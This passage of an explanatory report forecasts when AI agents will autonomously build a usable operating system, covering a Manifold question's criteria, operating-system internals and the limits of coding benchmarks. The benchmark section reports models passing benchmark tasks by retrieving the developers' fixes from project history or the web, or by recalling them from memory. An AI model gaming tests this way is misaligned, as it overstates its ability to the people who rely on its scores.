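# Forecasting when AI systems will autonomously build a usable operating system from scratch

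## What exactly is being forecast?

An operating system is the software that runs directly on a computer, shares out its processor, memory and devices, and lets other programs run. Large teams have spent years on each of the familiar ones, such as Windows, macOS and Linux. In 2026 Google and then Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that their AI models had written an operating system with no human help along the way. The question is when an AI system, given only an instruction, will produce an operating system that a person can use on a real computer. This may already have happened or may be years away, depending on how strictly the question is read.

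The core of an operating system is its kernel, which runs with full control of the hardware. It includes a scheduler, which picks the program that uses the processor next, and a memory manager, which keeps programs out of one another's memory. A fault in the kernel can stop the whole machine, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually ends only that program. A driver is code that lets the operating system control one kind of device, such as a disk or a keyboard. Developers often test new kernels in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, because they can recover from a crash there by just restarting it.

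An agent is an AI model that acts in a loop. It might write a file, run the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), read the errors and change the file, repeating this until it judges the task done. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around the model that let it work this way. Engineers also call it a harness, as Prithvi Rajasekaran does in Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). A scaffold can run many agents at once. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes 16 agents that worked on the same code.

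The public forecasting question closest to this milestone is *When will an AI be able to write an OS from scratch*, which a user called MaxHarms posted on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In October 2025 its traders expected a date around 2033. The question requires an AI that is told to make an operating system to deliver working software in under a day, without human feedback, oversight or assistance. The system must be at least as good as Windows 95 in basic services: a graphical interface, application scheduling, memory management, and control of hardware such as input and storage devices. It must run directly on a machine, not on top of another operating system, and the AI must write all of its software. It must also be stable enough to install Doom, a shooting game from 1993, and run it for two hours without crashing.

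The resolution criteria (the written conditions under which a forecasting question counts as answered) are generous. The AI may use general-purpose software libraries and copy the overall structure of an existing system. The result need only work on a single physical machine, and it may be somewhat buggy and insecure. Several of these allowances matter enough that removing just one would move the forecast date by years.

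### Without human help, in under a day

The ban on human help excludes operating systems that a person builds with an AI. People were already building these in 2025. *Building a 64-bit OS from Scratch with Claude Code* (2025) describes how a programmer prompted Anthropic's coding agent through building "Simplicity OS", in which every command is a word in the programming language Forth. In March 2026, a GitHub user called Viralcode used AI to generate the code for Vib-OS, which has windows and a look borrowed from macOS. If MaxHarms had allowed human guidance, the argument would now be about whether such systems are good enough, and the forecast date would probably be in 2026 or soon after.

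In the loose sense, "autonomous" means that nobody types anything after the first instruction. A stricter definition also considers what people prepared beforehand. A prompt can be a one-line request or a forty-page design document that settles every hard decision in advance, and people can also build such decisions into the scaffold. Carlini writes that his agent teams worked "without active human intervention", where "active" does not rule out a person having arranged the work. Google says that its agents built their operating system "from a single prompt", but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call that claim misleading in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*

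MaxHarms rules out "assistance" as well as feedback, which favours the stricter reading, but that reading can't be applied in full because every agent runs inside some scaffold and people helped build nearly all of them. A workable rule is to count a scaffold suited to any large program as a tool, and instructions for building an operating system in particular as help. MaxHarms also lets the AI consult digital models of humans, including uploads (simulated copies of a person's mind), so long as no living person takes part. That allowance makes no difference in 2026, but it confirms that the ban is aimed at the labour of living people and not at human knowledge.

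The one-day limit rules out a system built through months of trial and error. By comparison, Microsoft took about three years to get from the codename "Chicago" to the finished Windows 95. Without the limit, Anthropic's November 2026 build would be the leading candidate. According to CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude Fable 5.2 directed 1,000 agents for eight days, and the only human contribution was the order to create an operating system from scratch.

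The one-day limit can be counted in different ways. The programmer Matt Suiche had Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, write a kernel in 38 minutes. Suiche explains in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* that this figure means "active work", and the project kept growing for another eight days, mostly with a different model. Teams of agents complicate the count further. Google's build took 12 hours and 93 agents, according to company figures quoted in mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026). If the limit applied to the agents' combined working time, 93 agents would get about 15 minutes each, and Anthropic's thousand would get less than a minute and a half. MaxHarms more likely means elapsed time. In that case the limit doesn't cap the total amount of work, and a developer with more money can fit more of it into the same day.

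### As good as Windows 95

*Doing Windows, Part 10* (2022), a history of Windows 95, describes it as more compromised and less technically impressive than Windows NT, which Microsoft was developing alongside it. Microsoft meant NT for the newest and most powerful machines and Windows 95 for the everyday computers that people already owned. The Manifold question's comparison to Windows 95 shows that the system wanted is one with windows on a screen, a mouse, files that persist between sessions, and several programs open at once. Without that standard, a bare kernel might pass, and Suiche's kernel would then have settled the question in 2026.

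MaxHarms then removes much of what made Windows 95 hard to build by requiring the system to run on only one physical machine. Microsoft had to support a huge variety of hardware, but the AI can write one disk driver, one keyboard driver and one display driver for parts whose details it knows in advance. If the system had to run on any stranger's computer, neither of the 2026 builds would be close to qualifying, judging by what their makers have published, and the forecast date would be later.

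The phrase "at least as good as, say, Windows 95" still allows two very different readings of "usable": a loose one, in which each listed service exists in some form, and a strict one, in which each works as well as it did in Windows 95. For example, an AI-written system with a cooperative scheduler would pass the loose test but fail the strict one. In cooperative scheduling, an older and simpler design, one badly written program can freeze all the others. Windows 95 moved most programs to preemptive multitasking, in which the operating system takes the processor back from a program even if the program doesn't yield it.

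It is hard to tell from an operating system's appearance whether it is usable. CNews credits Vib-OS with windows and the ability to run games. Tom's Hardware's *AI vibe-coded operating system is so bad it can't even run Doom* reports that the same system did poorly on a nine-point check. It could not run Doom or connect to the internet, and its browser was really an image viewer. The two accounts are compatible, since simple games demand much less of a system than Doom does, but a screenshot of the desktop would not have revealed these failures.

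The requirement that the system run directly on a machine rules out another kind of imitation, a web page that looks like a desktop, with icons and movable windows, while a real operating system underneath does all the scheduling and memory management. Writing such a page is an ordinary coding job, and counting it would make the forecast date too early to be interesting. Emulators are harder to classify, because the new system behaves as if it had a computer to itself, but the emulator is a program running under Windows or Linux. MaxHarms writes of "one physical machine", so a system that has only ever started in an emulator probably doesn't qualify.

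Doom was a natural choice for a test tied to 1995. Doom Wiki cites an estimate that late that year more computers had Doom than had Windows 95, and Microsoft had begun its own Windows version of the game in mid-1994. Doom needs memory, a steady clock, fast graphics, keyboard input and files from a disk at the same time. *The Oracle of Doom*, a developer's account of using the game to check memory-handling code that an AI had repaired, calls it a great oracle (an independent means of telling whether a program's output is right) because it either runs or doesn't. The two hours matter because some faults build up slowly. A kernel that loses a little memory every second may run well for ten minutes and fail after an hour.

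The word "install" also requires the system to take in a program from outside. A developer can build Doom into the system so that it starts with the machine, but that would not demonstrate this ability. Google's statement that "we could play Doom on it" is therefore a weaker claim than the one MaxHarms needs. The Doom test keeps stability from being a matter of opinion, but it leaves much untested, and *The Oracle of Doom* names reliability, security and maintainability as qualities for which no comparable check exists. MaxHarms's tolerance of bugs and weak security is at least consistent with that.

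### No existing operating system code

The AI may neither import nor adapt existing operating system code. Without this rule, an agent could download the free Linux source code, make cosmetic changes and build a usable operating system within hours. The date being forecast would then already be well in the past.

General-purpose libraries are allowed, which is sensible, since few programmers write their own code for decompressing images. But it isn't always clear which libraries qualify. FatFs, for example, is a free library that lets small devices read and write files on a disk. It is general-purpose in that anyone can put it into any product, but it also does one of the jobs that define an operating system. A strict reader would say that an AI using FatFs had imported its file system, while a more lenient reader would allow it.

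Remembered code is an even harder case. Language models learn to program partly from public source code, including entire kernels, so an agent with no internet connection can still reproduce parts of Linux from memory. MaxHarms accepts a copied structure "as long as the code isn't verbatim", but the same criteria forbid adapting code, which leaves the status of close paraphrase unclear. Suiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a rewrite of the Windows NT kernel in Rust, with its components organised as in the original. Microsoft wrote NT mainly in C, so hardly a line of a Rust version could match word for word. The verbatim test is too weak because it would allow a faithful function-by-function translation, which is an adaptation in the ordinary sense of the word. Forbidding any code derived from a system the model has seen would be too strict, because no present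 model could qualify, and neither could a human programmer who had learned from a textbook. In practice, a judge can check whether substantial passages match known code, but only with access to the code.

### Proof, and who judges it

MaxHarms requires public proof that the AI did the task, although the AI doesn't have to be on sale. If a company's word were enough, Google's announcement of May 2026 would have made a serious case for a resolution that month. CNews notes that Anthropic had not released an installable copy of its system or the source code, so outsiders could not assess the code's quality, its security, or even the language it was written in. The criteria don't specify what would count as proof, such as a video, a download, or an outside audit.

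MaxHarms reserves the right to decide unclear cases and promises to hold a poll, so traders are forecasting both AI progress and how MaxHarms, or a few dozen voters, will interpret the word "assistance". In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one trader describes asking a question's creator for clarification and betting on the reply before the market catches up, and adds that traders can make money by guessing the creator's psychology. If nothing has qualified by 1 January 2044, the question resolves to 2044, so a bet on that year also covers every later year and "never".

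### Four levels of operating system

Since "an AI wrote an operating system" can describe very different achievements, it helps to sort them by what the finished software does.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bootable kernel | Starts on a machine or emulator and passes basic tests | Suiche's NT-style kernel, in the emulator QEMU |
| Single-application system | Starts and runs one demanding program | Google's build, which by the company's account could run Doom |
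| Desktop prototype | Offers windows, files, input and storage on at least one physical computer | Anthropic's build, by the company's account |
| Daily-use system | Supports ordinary work, reliably and on varied hardware | Windows 95 |

The Manifold question sits at the third level, the desktop prototype. The comparison to Windows 95 makes it harder, while the allowances for bugs and for running on a single machine make it easier. The question also requires running Doom, the typical test for the second level. A system with a desktop can still fail that test, as Vib-OS did.

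The levels don't cover how the software was built. A person working with an agent for a year and a thousand agents working alone for a week could produce the same desktop prototype, but only the second would be relevant to the forecast. Anthropic describes a system that runs on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers for disk, keyboard and network, stored files, windows and an installer. If that description is accurate, the system reaches the level MaxHarms had in mind, but building it took a week longer than the forecast allowed.

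## What must a usable operating system do, and what makes it hard to write?

The Manifold question describes an operating system mostly by what a user sees, such as windows, files and a working copy of Doom. Those features rely on about eight underlying parts, each of which depends on others. A window can't redraw until the scheduler gives its program time on the processor, and the scheduler can't take the processor back from a program until interrupts work. An error in one part can therefore show up much later in another part whose code is correct.

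Many of these parts are easiest to see in xv6, a small teaching kernel from MIT that Cox, Kaashoek and Morris (2016) explain function by function in *xv6*. The kernel gives programs only twenty services and has no networking or graphical windows. An agent that reproduced xv6 perfectly would have a bootable kernel but would still be far from the Manifold standard.

### Firmware and boot

When someone switches on a PC, the processor first runs firmware, a program stored in a chip on the main board. The firmware prepares the hardware and starts a boot loader, a small program that copies the kernel from disk into memory and runs it. The two main kinds of firmware are the older BIOS and the newer UEFI, and a kernel written for one may not start under the other. According to an undated installation guide for SerenityOS, a hobby operating system with its own desktop, the system runs only on BIOS-based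 PCs because it uses a BIOS feature for display output.

The boot loader has to choose where in memory to put the kernel, and xv6's uses the one-megabyte mark because devices occupy the addresses just below. But the kernel's code is built to run at an address just above two gigabytes, where a small machine may have no memory. The kernel's first instructions therefore turn on address translation, which maps the high addresses to the low memory. Translation must also map the low addresses to that memory at first, because the processor is still running at them when translation begins. Cox and colleagues explain that without the low mapping, the computer crashes on the next instruction.

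A kernel must also detect how much memory the machine has. xv6 assumes 240 megabytes, although Cox and colleagues write that it should check. This kind of mistake can stay hidden for a long time because a developer can set an emulator to provide exactly the amount the kernel assumes.

### Memory management

A program refers to its data by virtual addresses. The processor uses page tables, which the kernel fills in, to translate each virtual address into a physical address, which is a location in the memory chips. Each program has its own tables, so two programs can use the same virtual address to reach different memory, and neither can reach memory that its tables leave out.

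Translation works on pages, which are blocks of 4,096 bytes. On an ordinary 64-bit PC processor (the x86-64 family), a virtual address usually has 48 meaningful bits. The processor splits them into four table indexes of 9 bits each and an offset of 12 bits. Nine bits are enough to pick one of 512 entries in a table, and twelve bits are enough to pick one byte in a page. For example, the address 551,909,605,381, which programmers would write in hexadecimal as 8080604005, splits like this:

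| Part of the address | Bits | Value | Memory covered by one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table index | 47–39 | 1 | 512 gigabytes |
| Second table index | 38–30 | 2 | 1 gigabyte |
| Third table index | 29–21 | 3 | 2 megabytes |
| Fourth table index | 20–12 | 4 | 4 kilobytes (one page) |
| Offset in the page | 11–0 | 5 | |

The processor keeps the location of the first table in a register, a small store inside the processor. It reads entry 1 of that table, which contains the location of a second table. Entry 2 of the second table points to a third, and entry 3 of the third points to a fourth. Entry 4 of the fourth table contains the number of a physical page. If that number is 1,000, the page starts at byte 4,096,000 (1,000 × 4,096). Adding the offset of 5 gives the physical address 4,096,005.

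A single flat table would be simpler, but it would need 2³⁶ entries of 8 bytes each, or 512 gigabytes for every program. With a tree of tables, the kernel creates only the branches that a program uses. The 32-bit processors for which Cox and colleagues wrote xv6 use a two-level tree, with 10 bits for each index.

Each entry also contains flags. One shows whether the page is present, another whether programs may write to it, and another whether ordinary programs may use it at all or only the kernel. What happens when an entry is wrong depends on which part of it is wrong:

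- If the present flag is off by mistake, the processor stops the program and reports a page fault to the kernel. This is the easiest case to debug, because the error appears at the exact instruction that touched the page.
- If the entry contains page 1,001 instead of 1,000, the processor reports nothing. The program reads and writes at 4,100,101, which may belong to another program. That other program might crash an hour later, and its own code would contain no error.
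- If the flag that restricts a page to the kernel is wrong, everything appears to work, but any program can now read the kernel's data and perhaps change it.

A wrong entry higher in the tree does more damage. An error in the third table, for instance, sends up to 512 pages to the wrong place.

Correct tables can still produce wrong results, because processors keep copies of recent translations to save time. When the kernel changes an entry, it must also discard the old copies, including those held by other processors running the same program. If a developer forgets this step, the kernel works until a processor uses an old copy.

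Programs and the kernel can also keep using memory after freeing it. As a simple defence, xv6 overwrites every byte of a freed page with the value 1. Code that still relies on the page then reads garbage, which Cox and colleagues hope will make it "break faster".

### Interrupts

A processor normally runs one instruction after another. An interrupt makes it stop, save its place and jump to a piece of kernel code called a handler. A device can cause an interrupt to signal an event, such as the end of a disk read. A program can cause one by mistake, for example by dividing by zero, or on purpose, to request a service from the kernel. The kernel sets up a 256-entry table that gives the handler's address for each interrupt number. In xv6, numbers 0 to 31 are for errors, 32 to 63 for devices and 64 for requests from programs.

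When an interrupt arrives while a program is running, the processor switches into kernel mode, which allows full control of the hardware. It also switches to a separate stack (working memory for the running code) that belongs to the kernel, because a faulty program may have corrupted its own. The processor saves the program's position there, and the handler saves the other registers. When the handler finishes, it restores everything in reverse order, and the program continues as if it had not been interrupted. If the handler restores one register wrongly, the kernel may keep running normally, but the program resumes its calculation with a wrong number.

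A worse mistake is to have no working handler. If the processor can't start the handler for a fault, it tries a second handler, for a "double fault". If it can't start that one either, a triple fault occurs and the computer resets. According to OSDev Wiki's *Triple Fault*, one frequent cause is a kernel stack that has run out of space. The processor tries to save its position on the stack, which causes a new fault, and the attempt to report the new fault fails for the same reason. The tutorial series *Writing an OS in Rust* notes that software can't catch a triple fault.

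### Scheduling

A computer usually runs more programs than it has processors, so the kernel switches each processor rapidly between programs. The kernel sets a timer to interrupt the processor, for example 100 times a second, and at each interrupt it can switch the processor to another program. Preemptive multitasking in Windows 95 works this way.

A context switch moves the processor from one program to another. In xv6, the kernel saves the outgoing program's registers on that program's kernel stack and records where the stack ends. It then switches to another stack and loads the registers saved there earlier. That stack also holds the return address, so the switching function returns to different code from the code that called it. xv6 does this twice for each change of program, once to enter the scheduler and once to leave it. Cox and colleagues call the implementation some of the most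 opaque code in the system.

When several things happen at once, a developer also has to deal with race conditions, which are errors that depend on the exact timing of events. Cox and colleagues give the example of two processors that each add a request to a shared list of disk requests. Each processor first links its request to the current first item, and then makes its request the new first item. If both processors do the first step before either does the second, both requests link to the same old item. The first processor then puts its request at the front, and the second processor replaces it with its own. The first request is no longer in the list, so the disk never carries it out, and the program that made it may wait forever.

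The usual solution is a lock, a marker that only one processor can hold at a time. Each processor takes the lock before it touches the list and releases it afterwards. But locks create problems of their own:

- If one piece of code takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, each can end up waiting for the other. This is a deadlock, and developers avoid it by having all code take locks in the same order.
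- An interrupt can arrive while the disk code holds a lock. If the interrupt handler needs the same lock, it waits for code that can't continue until the handler finishes. xv6 prevents this by turning off interrupts on a processor for as long as it holds any lock.
- A program may check a queue, find it empty and prepare to sleep, which means giving up the processor until something arrives. If another processor adds an item just before the program falls asleep, its wake-up signal finds no sleeping program and does nothing. The program then sleeps, although its item is already there.

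All these rules concern how distant pieces of code interact. A function can look correct on its own and still break the kernel because it takes a lock that its caller already holds. This makes kernels harder to divide among many programmers or agents than most other software, because whoever writes one part needs to know which locks the other parts take and in what order.

### System calls

An ordinary program can't directly read a disk or change a page table, because the processor blocks the instructions needed outside kernel mode. The program has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do the work. It puts the service's number and the request's details in agreed places, then runs a special instruction that enters the kernel at a fixed point. The kernel checks the request, carries it out and returns a result.

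The typical mistake is a missing check. When xv6 loads a new program, the program's file specifies where in memory each part should go and how large it is. The kernel adds these two numbers and checks that the sum is below the kernel's own memory. But a 32-bit sum that passes about 4.29 billion starts again from zero. Without an extra check for this, a malicious file could give a start address inside the kernel and a size so large that the sum wraps round to 4,096. The sum would pass the test, and the kernel would copy the attacker's code over its own. xv6 has the extra check, but Cox and colleagues think it probably has other gaps, and they write that real kernels "have a long history of missing checks".

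The set of system calls also determines which existing programs can run without changes. For example, xv6 lacks lseek, which moves to a chosen position in an open file. Doom keeps its levels, pictures and sounds in one large file and reads from different places in it, so running the game on xv6 would require either adding lseek or an equivalent, or adapting the game's code.

### File storage

Restarting a computer clears most software faults, because the kernel begins again with empty memory. Rosenblum points out in *File System Crash Recovery* that this doesn't help with files, which people expect to survive. The file system is the part of the kernel that arranges files on the disk, and any mistake it writes there remains after the restart.

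Adding one block of data to a file takes three separate writes. The file system must write the data, update the record of which blocks belong to the file (the inode), and update the record of which blocks on the disk are in use (the bitmap). It may delay these writes to save time. Arpaci-Dusseau's *Crash Consistency* gives delays of 5 or 30 seconds as an example. If the power fails after only one or two of the three writes, the disk is left with only part of the update.

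The course notes for CPSC 331 (2026) describe what happens when only two of the three writes succeed. If the data write is missing, the file contains whatever was in the block before. If the inode write is missing, the data is on the disk but no file refers to it. If the bitmap write is missing, the file contains its new data and looks fine, but the disk's records list the block as free. The file system may later give that block to a second file, and the two files then overwrite each other's data. The lecture slides for COMP 530 stress that this damage can happen long after the crash.

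Journaling prevents this by writing every change twice. The file system first writes all three blocks to a reserved area of the disk, the journal. It then adds a short commit record, which either reaches the disk whole or not at all, to show that the set is complete. Only then does it write the blocks to their proper places. After a power failure, the file system reads the journal. If it finds a commit record, it repeats the three writes, which does no harm if some had already succeeded. Otherwise, it ignores the unfinished set, and the file stays as it was before the change.

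The order of these steps is easy to get wrong because modern disk controllers may rearrange requests. If the commit record reaches the disk before the blocks it covers, a restart between the two writes copies garbage into the file system. An operating system could run Doom for two hours every day without exposing this error, so to find it a developer has to cut the power, or simulate doing so, at many different points.

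### Device drivers

Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers* defines a driver's one job as translating between a particular device's interface and a general interface for devices of its kind. The file system can then request block 500 from any disk, regardless of manufacturer. According to Cox and colleagues, the drivers in many operating systems together contain more code than the core of the kernel.

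The kernel first has to find the devices. On a PC, most of them are on a bus called PCI or its successor, PCI Express. The kernel reads an identification number at each possible position on the bus. The result is all ones if the position is empty; otherwise, the number identifies the manufacturer and the model. For example, 8086 followed by 100E (both in hexadecimal) means a particular Intel network card, which the emulator QEMU also imitates. The kernel looks for a driver that lists this pair. The driver then finds out from the device which memory addresses control it, and operates it by reading and writing at those addresses.

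A driver for the right chip may still not support every variant of it. The SerenityOS hardware list includes a common Realtek network chip in variants B, E, E-VL and H, and describes support for the others as work in progress.

A fast device uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the computer's memory itself, instead of passing its data through the processor one piece at a time. A network card's driver sets aside a buffer, gives the card the buffer's physical address and lets the processor do other work. When a message arrives, the card copies it into the buffer and interrupts the processor.

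DMA usually bypasses the page tables, which leads to several typical mistakes. In the earlier example, the driver has to give the card the physical address 4,096,005, because the card can't translate the virtual address 551,909,605,381. A buffer that crosses into a second page is more dangerous, because the two pages are adjacent in the program's virtual memory but the second could be anywhere in physical memory. If the driver gives the card only the first address, the card continues into physical page 1,001 and overwrites whatever is there. The same damage occurs if the kernel reuses a buffer before the card has finished with it. Many machines have a unit that can limit which memory a device may reach, but the kernel has to set it up.

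Drivers are also difficult because writing them requires facts about the device that reasoning alone can't supply. xv6's disk driver writes specific values to numbered ports, and if one value is wrong, the disk does something other than what was intended. Cox and colleagues describe device interfaces as sometimes complex and poorly documented. A language model may have learned these details for a common device, but for an obscure one, the only evidence available may be the device's behaviour.

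### Windows and input

To show a picture, software writes colours into a framebuffer, a region of memory that the display hardware reads many times a second. In a system with windows, one program usually controls the framebuffer and combines the contents of all the windows into a single image. Andreas, the founder of SerenityOS, lists such a program, called WindowServer, among the system's features. It runs outside the kernel, like any other program.

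A single key press involves nearly every part described so far. Suppose that a music player is running and the user presses A in a text editor, on a machine with an old-style PS/2 keyboard:

1. The keyboard controller stores the number 30, the code for the A key, and turns on a status bit to show that data is waiting. It then signals an interrupt.
2. The processor stops the music player, saves its registers and finds the keyboard handler in the interrupt table.
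3. The keyboard driver reads the 30, translates it into "A pressed" and adds this event to a queue. It marks the window server as ready to run, because the window server was asleep waiting for that queue. The music player then continues.
4. At a later timer interrupt, the scheduler switches to the window server, which collects the event with a system call. The window server looks up which window is active and passes the event to the text editor.
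5. The scheduler switches to the text editor, which adds the letter to its document and draws it in a piece of memory that it shares with the window server. It then reports which rectangle of the window has changed.
6. The window server copies that rectangle to the framebuffer, leaving out any part that another window covers, and the letter appears at the next refresh of the display.

If the letter doesn't appear, the screen looks the same whatever the cause. The driver may have left the code in the controller, the wake-up signal may have arrived just before the window server went to sleep, or the editor may have reported the wrong rectangle. A developer has to check each step separately, and an agent looking only at a screenshot couldn't tell which step to check first.

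Most modern keyboards connect by USB, so supporting them requires a driver for the USB controller and another for the keyboard. Some firmware can make a USB keyboard look like a PS/2 keyboard to the operating system, but the SerenityOS guide warns that this imitation can be buggy and recommends real PS/2 devices.

### Why is it so hard to see what went wrong?

When an ordinary program fails, the operating system usually stops it and leaves an error message. A new kernel has nothing underneath it to do this. After an early triple fault, the machine restarts, reaches the same fault and restarts again. *Triple Faults*, course material from Berkeley's CS 162, warns that print statements might not help, because the machine may reset before the printing code is ready.

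The traditional remedy is a serial port, a very simple connector that sends text to another computer. *Serial Debugging*, a guide from Haiku, another independent operating system, describes how to connect a second computer by cable to record the messages. A kernel developer writing on kamkow1lair.pl (2026) says a serial driver takes about 30 lines. Many modern PCs lack the port, and on those the developer needs a working graphics or USB driver to see any messages. Both are far more complicated than the code the developer is trying to test.

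Timing errors are also hard to find because they occur rarely. In the disk example, the two processors must reach the same few instructions at almost the same moment, so the kernel may pass a test thousands of times before it fails. Adding a print statement can change the timing enough to make the error disappear. Cox and colleagues invite students to remove the protection from xv6's disk list and see how hard it is to cause the failure on purpose. They add that xv6 probably still has some races, even though it is small and MIT has used it for teaching. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a kernel is correct than it is for most programs, and an agent that stops when its tests pass may stop too early.

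An emulator solves part of the problem by providing a serial port that sends its text straight to a file and by letting a developer pause the whole machine and examine it. This suits agents well, since they can run an emulator with typed commands and read the output as text. *Writing an OS in Rust* tests its kernel in QEMU, which is less realistic than real hardware but much simpler, as long as the kernel needs only standard devices that QEMU supports well.

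But an emulator can run code that would fail on a real computer. The developer at kamkow1lair.pl finds QEMU "a little too loose" about processor features, stack alignment and device behaviour. An emulated disk may also respond so quickly that a driver works even if it doesn't wait for the disk. And an emulator offers a short, familiar list of devices, while the devices in real laptops vary by manufacturer. The SerenityOS guide says that the project had tested one of its Intel network drivers only in the emulators QEMU and VirtualBox, and that the driver "may work" with real cards.

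SerenityOS shows what it can take to move an operating system from an emulator to real hardware. It already had a desktop and many of its own programs when a developer called sdomi set out to run it on a Dell Chromebook, a cheap laptop with an Intel processor. In a passage that OSNews quotes, sdomi jokes that running the system in the QEMU emulator instead of on real hardware was an "obvious oversight". Some readers replied that the founder had made that choice deliberately.

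To get SerenityOS running on a Chromebook, sdomi first had to get messages out of the laptop. Hackaday reports that the Chromebook's USB debugging didn't work, so sdomi squeezed a small circuit board inside the case and wired it to the serial connection and the firmware chip. SerenityOS's messages still didn't arrive, because the Chromebook isn't built like a standard PC and its serial port wasn't at the usual address. After sdomi redirected the messages, work could begin on a storage driver. OSNews reports that the first visible result was a desktop with a corrupted picture.

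SerenityOS's hardware list includes a Dell netbook and an HP laptop that start to a graphical desktop, so Hackaday seems to have been wrong to suggest that this might be the only laptop running the system on real hardware. Some parts of those two machines don't work, though. The HP's trackpad, for example, moves the pointer but can't scroll. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the choice of computer. The Manifold question requires only one physical machine, and a sensible builder would pick one that makes debugging easy. The developer at kamkow1lair.pl paid about $70 for a small HP computer with two serial ports, PS/2 connectors and a setting that turns off all but one processor core, which helps separate timing errors from other errors.

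An agent could write the code for such a machine, but it can't buy the machine, plug in the cables or open the case. A person would have to set up the computer beforehand so that the agent could load a new kernel, restart the machine and read the output. Otherwise, the agent would have to finish its work in an emulator and hand over a system that had never run on a real computer. MaxHarms bans human assistance but doesn't mention test equipment, so it is unclear whether setting up the machine in advance would count as assistance.

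## How does this task differ from what coding benchmarks measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many AI models attempt, usually with automatic grading. Benchmark scores are the most common evidence of how well agents write software, but they are limited evidence for forecasting when an agent will write an operating system, because in the best-known coding benchmarks the agent works on software that already exists.

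SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives the original problem report and the project's code as it was just before the developers fixed the problem. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change. Some of those tests fail until the problem is fixed, and the rest check that everything else still works. In one problem, Django, a toolkit for building websites, searched its database even when someone tried to log in without a username. The developers fixed this with two lines of code that stop the search if the username or password is missing.

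SWE-bench Pro works in the same way but has longer tasks, which come from changes that added features. A task might be to add a new export format to an existing program. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In Terminal-Bench, the agent gets a command line and a job to finish, which need not involve writing much code. For example, the agent might have to compile the Linux kernel and start it in an emulator, but it would not have to write any of the kernel. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 42.7%, on a Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI.

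### Why did OpenAI withdraw its support for both SWE-bench sets?

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out what was limiting the models, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem report. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

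These flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, so an agent that solved all the others would score about 84%. The leading models therefore had almost no room left to improve. They could score higher only by guessing the missing details or by already knowing them. OpenAI found signs of such knowledge in every leading model it checked. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the developers' fix for one problem after seeing only the problem's ID.

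OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

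The best score that OpenAI cites for SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than an honest agent should be able to get. The engineers judged about 66% of the tasks sound and another 9% flawed mainly because their tests check too little, which makes those tasks easier. An agent that passed all of these tasks and no others would score about 75%. Either the engineers were too harsh, or models passed some of the broken tasks by guessing luckily or already knowing the answers.

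Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed all of those fixes, so it could apparently have solved most of the tasks without them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying.

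These flaws distort forecasts more than rankings, because a forecast depends on how fast scores rise. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six percentage points in half a year, which may reflect a shortage of fair problems left to solve rather than a slowdown in AI progress. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, but an unknown part of that came from copied answers. Neither trend is a good basis for predicting when agents will manage a much larger task.

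### Is code that passes the tests good code?

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, checked by hand whether developers could accept agents' changes without substantial extra work (METR, 2025). It looked for missing tests, missing documentation and poorly written code, as well as wrong behaviour. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, applies a similar standard to 150 tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults would make them reject a change. An agent whose change has any of those faults scores zero on that task.

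In one task, the agent must create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user still sees the correct text, but the maintainer counted this as a failure because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line of each long warning will go to the new place.

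In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the public leaderboard now shows version 2.0, so later scores may not be comparable.

MaxHarms doesn't require code that a maintainer would accept, so in this respect FrontierCode is stricter than the Manifold question. But the `LOG_WARNING` mistake would also matter to an agent working alone on an operating system. A kernel contains many assumptions of this kind, such as which locks a function's caller already holds. If an agent leaves them scattered through its code, its later changes may break its earlier work.

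### Building a whole program

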